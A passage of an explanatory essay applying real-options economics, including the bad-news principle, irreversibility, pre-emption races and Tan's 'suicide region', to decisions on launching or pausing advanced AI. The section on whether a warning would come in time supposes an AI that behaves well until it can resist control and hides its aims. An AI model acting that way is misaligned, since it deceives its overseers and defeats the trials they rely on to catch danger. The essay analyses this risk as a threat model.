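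He is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. People can suffer these in the first period and apply the lesson in the second, but if the harm is everyone's death, nobody is left to apply it.

### When the question is how much

Bernanke's investor usually has to build a whole project or none of it, and someone deciding on a single launch faces the same kind of choice. In the models of Acemoglu, Lensman and Gans, people can also choose the scale. News can then matter by changing the scale they choose, even if no possible finding would make them stop.

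Suppose a government is choosing what share x of its hospitals should use an AI system it could never remove. The net benefit is θx − x²/2, where θ is either 0.8 or 0.4, with equal odds. The best share is 80 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second. If the government will never learn which is true, it should equip 60 per cent. If it will find out next year, and can then add more hospitals at an extra cost of 0.05 per unit of x, it should equip only 45 per cent now.

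Neither piece of news would make the government regret having started. It holds back because the worse news would leave it with too many hospitals using the system. Bernanke's principle still applies at the margin. The government should equip 45 per cent now even if the good value of θ were 1.0 instead of 0.8, but only 35 per cent if the bad value were 0.3. The principle is weaker as an objection to caution, though, because someone who wants a smaller start doesn't have to name a finding that would show the whole project to be a mistake.

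*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general condition for when expected learning reduces today's commitment. It compares two people who are equally uncertain today, one of whom will learn more before making a second decision. Let x be today's commitment, π the beliefs the person will hold after the news, and J(x, π) the best expected payoff from then on. The condition depends on the slope of J with respect to x, which is the value of committing slightly more today. If that slope is a concave function of π at the best x, the person who expects to learn more should commit the same amount or less. If it is convex, that person should commit the same amount or more. If it is neither, the answer depends on what kind of information is coming.

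A function is concave if spreading out its inputs around the same average never raises its average value. The hospital example shows why concavity captures the effect of bad news. After good news, having equipped one more unit today saves the government 0.05, however good the news was. After bad news, the extra unit is worth θ − x, which is negative and falls with θ. More informative news spreads out the possible estimates of θ, which lowers the average value of the extra unit because the gain after good news can't exceed 0.05.

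Epstein shows that his condition favours caution in several cases. A planner who can turn farmland into highways, but not back again, should build less now if better information is coming. A firm that can order machinery now or pay more for it later should place a smaller first order. For all-or-nothing choices, he shows directly that the prospect of better information never weakens the case for waiting.

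In his example of saving, by contrast, someone divides their wealth between three periods, and whatever they spend is gone. Before deciding how much to save in the second period, they may learn what return those savings will earn. The prospect of this news gives them a reason to spend less in the first period, so that they have more wealth left to use once it comes. But the news also makes the future better, so they have less need to save for it. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra wealth loses its value to someone. If it is above 1, better information makes the person spend more in the first period.

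For example, suppose a person with relative risk aversion of 2 cares equally about all three periods. Their savings keep their value until the second period, and whatever they save then will either quadruple or lose three-quarters of its value, with equal odds. They should spend 29.7 per cent of their wealth in the first period if they will learn the return before deciding how much to spend in the second, and 28.9 per cent if they won't. The difference is small, but its direction is opposite to the usual advice.

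*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that expecting to learn more favours caution in more cases than economists had generally recognised. It also finds that this does not hold when people are unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another, which fits Epstein's example. Neither paper discusses AI, but something similar could happen there. A government that expected to learn next year how to contain most misuse might reasonably allow wider use this year, because caution today would be less necessary to protect the future.

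### Would a warning come in time?

The best argument for going ahead is that people can't judge the safety of a system from theory or from much weaker systems. Gans makes this point about harms that depend on human behaviour, and Koh and Sanguanmoo say that scaling up AI has already taught people a great deal. Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress once a launch-ready system exists. These are good reasons to build systems and try them out, but they don't all support a launch, since Bostrom's plan is to build the system and then hold it back.

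The opposing argument is that the decisive evidence would come after the point of no return. An AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist control would pass a limited trial. Even without deception, people might discover a problem too late to change course. Gans warns that by the time harms emerge, developers may have taken one AI architecture so far that switching to a safer one is difficult or impossible. He compares this with nuclear power, where military needs shaped early reactor choices and later choices followed the same path. He suggests funding research on other architectures so there is something to switch to.

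The two sides disagree mainly about how likely a dangerous system is to give a usable warning. Suppose a system is either safe or certain to cause a catastrophe if launched, and people plan to run a trial and launch if they see no warning. The table shows the value of that plan, ignoring the loss from delay:

| Share of dangerous systems that give a warning in time | If the chance of danger is 20% | If it is 60% |
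|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.62 | −0.14 |

Launching without a trial is worth 0.60 to someone who puts the danger at 20 per cent and −0.20 to someone who puts it at 60 per cent. The first person gains from any trial that can give warnings, though at a warning rate of 10 per cent the gain is only 0.02, which a short delay could cancel. The second should go ahead with the plan only if more than a third of dangerous systems would give a warning in time. At a lower rate, even a trial that gave no warning would not justify a launch.

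The share is probably high for harms that grow gradually with use, such as fraud or misinformation, because a small rollout would produce small examples of them. It could be close to zero for a system that becomes dangerous only above some level of ability, or that hides its aims. So someone can support wide trials of current systems and still doubt that a clean trial of a superintelligence would be much evidence of its safety. To answer that doubt, a supporter of the trial would need to say how a dangerous system would behave differently from a safe one while people could still shut it down.

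## What if someone else can launch first?

Bernanke's investor has no rivals, but a developer that pauses to run tests may be unable to stop others from launching first. Waiting is worth much less if rivals can take the opportunity itself by moving first. If they only reduce the profits that everyone earns in good times, the best time to invest doesn't change.

### When rivals take only the high profits

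Suppose any number of firms can buy the widget machine for 1,600, and each is too small to affect the price of widgets. The price is 200 this year, and next year demand would push it to either 300 or 100 if no new firms entered. At 300, new firms would enter and make more widgets until the price fell to about 145, where a new machine only just pays for itself. Nobody would enter at 100, so the bad price stays the same.

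| | Buy now | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only firm | 600 | 773 | 173 |
| One of many firms | −173 | 0 | 173 |

Competition, like a price ceiling, lowers the value of both plans by the same amount, here 773. The gain from waiting therefore stays the same, and so does the price at which firms should first buy. If next year's price may be 50 per cent higher or lower than today's, that price is 249 with or without competitors. Buying at 249 is worth 1,143 to a firm with no competitors but nothing to one of many competing firms.

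In *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium*, Leahy (1993) showed that the best investment rule for a solitary firm can also be the best in a competitive market, even though the firms' own investment affects the price there. Maoz gives a short proof based on the bad news principle. If every firm waited for a price above the solitary firm's trigger, any one of them could gain by entering at the trigger instead. If they all entered below the trigger, their entry would keep the price from rising further, and a machine would not be worth its cost if the price could fall but not rise. The proof assumes that the firms are identical, know the price, and are each too small to push it below the trigger by entering.

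### When only one can have the prize

Suppose there is only one machine for sale, and a rival may buy it during the year with probability q. Waiting is then worth (1 − q) × 773, so it is better than buying now only if q is below about 22 per cent. If the good price were 500 instead of 300, the limit would be about 10 per cent. As with the background hazard, good news affects the timing, because a firm that loses the machine also loses the good years.

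The rival can do the same calculation. If each firm expects the other to buy after good news, each will try to buy slightly earlier. Economists call this pre-emption. The firms keep bringing the date forward until buying first is no better than losing the machine. A firm that loses the machine gets nothing, so they stop at a price of about 145, where buying breaks even on average. A firm without rivals would have waited until the price reached 249. The winner buys with no allowance for bad news and will lose money if the price falls.

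### When a rival's launch endangers everyone

A firm that stays out of the widget market avoids the losses if the price falls, but if a country refuses to launch a superintelligence, its people can still die in a catastrophe caused by another country's launch.

Take the 20 per cent example, in which waiting for the news gains 0.075 and f, the loss from delay, is 0.02. Suppose first that it doesn't matter who launches, because everyone would share the benefits. If someone else launches before the news arrives, the party that waited has prevented nothing. So if q is the probability of that happening, the party should wait only if

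(1 − q) × 0.075 > f.

(This counts all of f as lost, although a rival's early launch would bring some of the benefits sooner.)

| Chance that someone else launches first | Gain from waiting, before subtracting f |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.075 |
| 25% | 0.056 |
| 50% | 0.038 |
| 75% | 0.019 |
| 90% | 0.008 |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as q is below about 73 per cent. That condition is easy to meet with one rival but harder with many. If ten other developers each independently have a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that they all do is 35 per cent, and the gain is 0.026. With twenty, the chance is 12 per cent and the gain is only 0.009, so the party should launch.

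If the news is bad, the other developers must also hold back after it arrives. If the estimated risk rises to 65 per cent and one developer launches anyway, everyone bears the expected loss of 0.30 that waiting was supposed to avoid.

The limit on q is much lower if it matters who wins. Suppose a rival's success would leave the party no better off than if nobody had launched, while a catastrophe would still be worth −1 to it. A rival's launch is then worth −0.2 to the party, compared with 0.6 for its own. The party should wait only if q is below about 6 per cent. Two governments can therefore agree about the danger and about what they might learn but disagree about waiting, because one would mind losing the race much more.

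### A race that both sides expect to lose by

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a revised version of *The Suicide Region*, models a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Deploying it costs I. With probability π it is safe and brings a benefit V, of which the country that came second gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D. The two payoffs are:

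Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose that I is 10, D is 100, the chance of safety is 80 per cent, and the winner takes everything, so S is zero. A country prefers leading to following once V exceeds 12.5, but leading has a positive expected value only if V exceeds 37.5. In the range between these figures, which Tan calls the suicide region, each country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If V is 30, for example, leading has an expected value of −6 and following has an expected value of −20.

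If D rises to 1,000, the lower figure stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 262.5. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe doesn't deter the race and only widens the range in which countries deploy at an expected loss. With D at 100, a planner who cared about both countries would count D twice and wait until V reached 62.5.

The race also means that evidence of danger has to be worse to stop a country from deploying. With V at 30 and D at 100, a country without a rival should deploy only if the risk of catastrophe is below about 15 per cent. In the race, each country prefers leading to following at any risk below 67 per cent. News that raised the risk from 10 to 50 per cent would therefore stop a country without a rival but not the two in the race.

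Tan argues that even a "warning shot", a serious accident that most people survive, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. This follows if the accident only shows that a catastrophe would be worse than people thought. An accident that shows a catastrophe is more likely can slow the race, because a failed launch wins nothing, but in this example the risk would have to rise above 67 per cent.

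An accident could even speed up the race if each country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, though at most one of them can be right. D then no longer cancels out, because each country expects a greater chance of catastrophe if its rival wins. A country that puts its own chance of safety at 80 per cent and its rival's at 75 per cent prefers leading once V exceeds 6.25, rather than 12.5.

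### Is the rival certain to launch?

The cancellation depends on Tan's assumption that the follower gets the payoff of a country whose rival has already deployed. If neither country deploys, both get zero, which is better than the −6 from leading.

Suppose each country is unsure whether the other will deploy, and that if neither deploys now, neither ever will. If the chance that the rival deploys is q, holding back is worth −20q, which is better than the −6 from leading as long as q is below 30 per cent. If D is 1,000, leading is worth −186 and holding back is worth −200q, so the limit rises to 93 per cent. As long as each country has some doubt that the other will deploy, a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier, which is the opposite of Tan's conclusion.

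Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that their model describes countries deciding whether to race, while his describes a race already under way, where each side assumes the other is accelerating. That is a fair description of the difference, but it means his result shows what countries will do once they are sure their rival will launch. It does not establish whether they should be sure, and treaties and inspections could affect that.

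The model also does not calculate the value of waiting for news. Tan compares payoffs at the moment of deployment and leaves that calculation to future work. He also assumes two identical countries that care only about average outcomes. The paper is a draft dated May 2026 and does not appear to have been peer reviewed. In the December 2025 version, the formula for the legal liability needed to stop the race gives zero when the winner takes everything, which cannot be right. The revision puts the liability at 2D.

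Tan acknowledges that no country or company could pay 2D if D were the cost of global ruin. He thinks smaller liabilities could still help, especially if developers had to post the money in advance and lost it if they deployed a system without a safety certificate. He also proposes sharing the prize. In the example, giving the follower 40 per cent of V would raise the point at which countries prefer to lead from 12.5 to 62.5, the level the planner would choose. With an even split, neither country would gain anything by going first.

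### Would anyone act on bad news?

A developer gains nothing from bad news it would ignore, even if it has no rivals. Bostrom writes that the value of safety testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to let the results change what they do. In the 20 per cent example, if the developer would cancel its launch only a quarter of the time when results were bad, the gain from waiting would fall from 0.075 to 0.019. That is less than the 0.02 lost by waiting, so the tests would not justify the delay.

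Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Some would make people less willing to act on later warnings. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would be useful. If calls for a pause are ignored and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave the warning lose credibility. A campaign may also provoke AI companies and their supporters into playing down the risk and pushing safety researchers aside.

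Other failures would make it more likely that someone else launches first. Development may go underground or move to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security may shift development to the military, where there would be less openness and perhaps less competent safety work. Countries may cheat on an agreement, and the campaign for delay may draw governments' attention to the technology's strategic importance.

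A pause could also make the eventual launch more dangerous. If hardware and algorithms kept improving while AI development stopped, AI might become much more capable suddenly when development resumed, before people had time to get used to weaker systems. Bostrom also worries that enforcing a pause would require a powerful control apparatus, which could push the world towards totalitarianism. He calls these failures "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so we can't conclude from them that a pause would do more harm than good. He notes that a failed campaign for a pause might still do some good, such as by bringing more money into safety research.

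The last failure on Bostrom's list is a pause that never ends. He compares people who keep postponing the launch to a swimmer who keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. Ordinary discounting could explain the swimmer's behaviour only if the rate were about 50 per cent a minute.

The pauses that best restrain rivals are also the hardest to end. A developer with a lead can use some of it to pause and take extra precautions, and the pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up. If the lead is six months, news due within six months keeps its full value, because nobody else can launch before then. But Bostrom thinks that current leads are only a few months and that it is unclear who is ahead. An international ban could hold everyone back for much longer, but if it outlived its purpose, development could not continue anywhere.

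The payoffs in the 20 per cent example allow a rough comparison of these dangers. If everyone shares the benefits, cutting the chance of a rival's launch from 50 per cent to zero adds about 0.038 to the gain from waiting. A permanent ban would lose the 0.675 that waiting is otherwise worth. A ban that prevents a rival's launch is therefore worthwhile if the chance that it never ends is below about 5.6 per cent. Bostrom also suggests a more limited agreement. If the United States and China were level when dangerous systems were about to appear, they could both suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

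### When the news itself does harm

Learning something can never leave Bernanke's investor worse off, because he can ignore it. But it can leave him worse off if his rivals learn it too. For example, if inspections show that a rival is about to launch, Tan expects the country that is behind to deploy an unsafe system first, in self-defence. The same inspections would have reassured both countries earlier, when neither was close to launching.

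News can also destroy an agreement that would have helped everyone. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some bargains are possible only while the parties don't know how things will turn out. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy against lightning, but only before lightning strikes the house.

The paper's main example is a bargain between the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. Each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is then worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so both sides would much prefer to take 5,000 each.

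Now suppose they learn who is ahead. The surplus in the table is what remains of the 10,000 units after giving each side just enough to make it accept a deal:

| Chance that the leading side wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

The leading side would refuse an even split if its chances were above about 92 per cent. Neither side can expect the odds to move in its favour on average, and any move away from even odds reduces the surplus. Forethought therefore concludes that, in theory, both should want to agree as early as possible. A side that is ahead may want to hold out, but the other can offer it a larger share to settle now.

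The gains from sharing depend on how the two sides value resources. If they valued the last unit as much as the first, the gamble would be worth about 5,000 units to each, and sharing would gain them nothing in this example. They might still want to share because, as Tan argues, sharing removes the incentive to launch an unsafe system first.

Forethought also considers a case against early agreements, which is that people may sign away things whose value they don't yet understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth, and most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little. An expiry or review date limits the damage from such mistakes. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the countries that signed it didn't know what the continent's resources would be worth. But if an AI agreement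 had an expiry date, both sides might race for a stronger bargaining position as the date approached.

The harm comes from learning who will win, which is different from learning whether a launch is safe. Two countries could agree to share the benefits while neither knows who is ahead, and then wait together for evidence about the danger. But the agreement would have to hold after one of them discovered that it could take everything, and sanctions and a bad reputation would hardly deter a country in that position. Forethought suggests that the two could grow at the same pace while inspecting each other, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to uphold the agreement. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that something like this could work, but nobody has tested such arrangements, and a country might still build a decisive advantage in secret.
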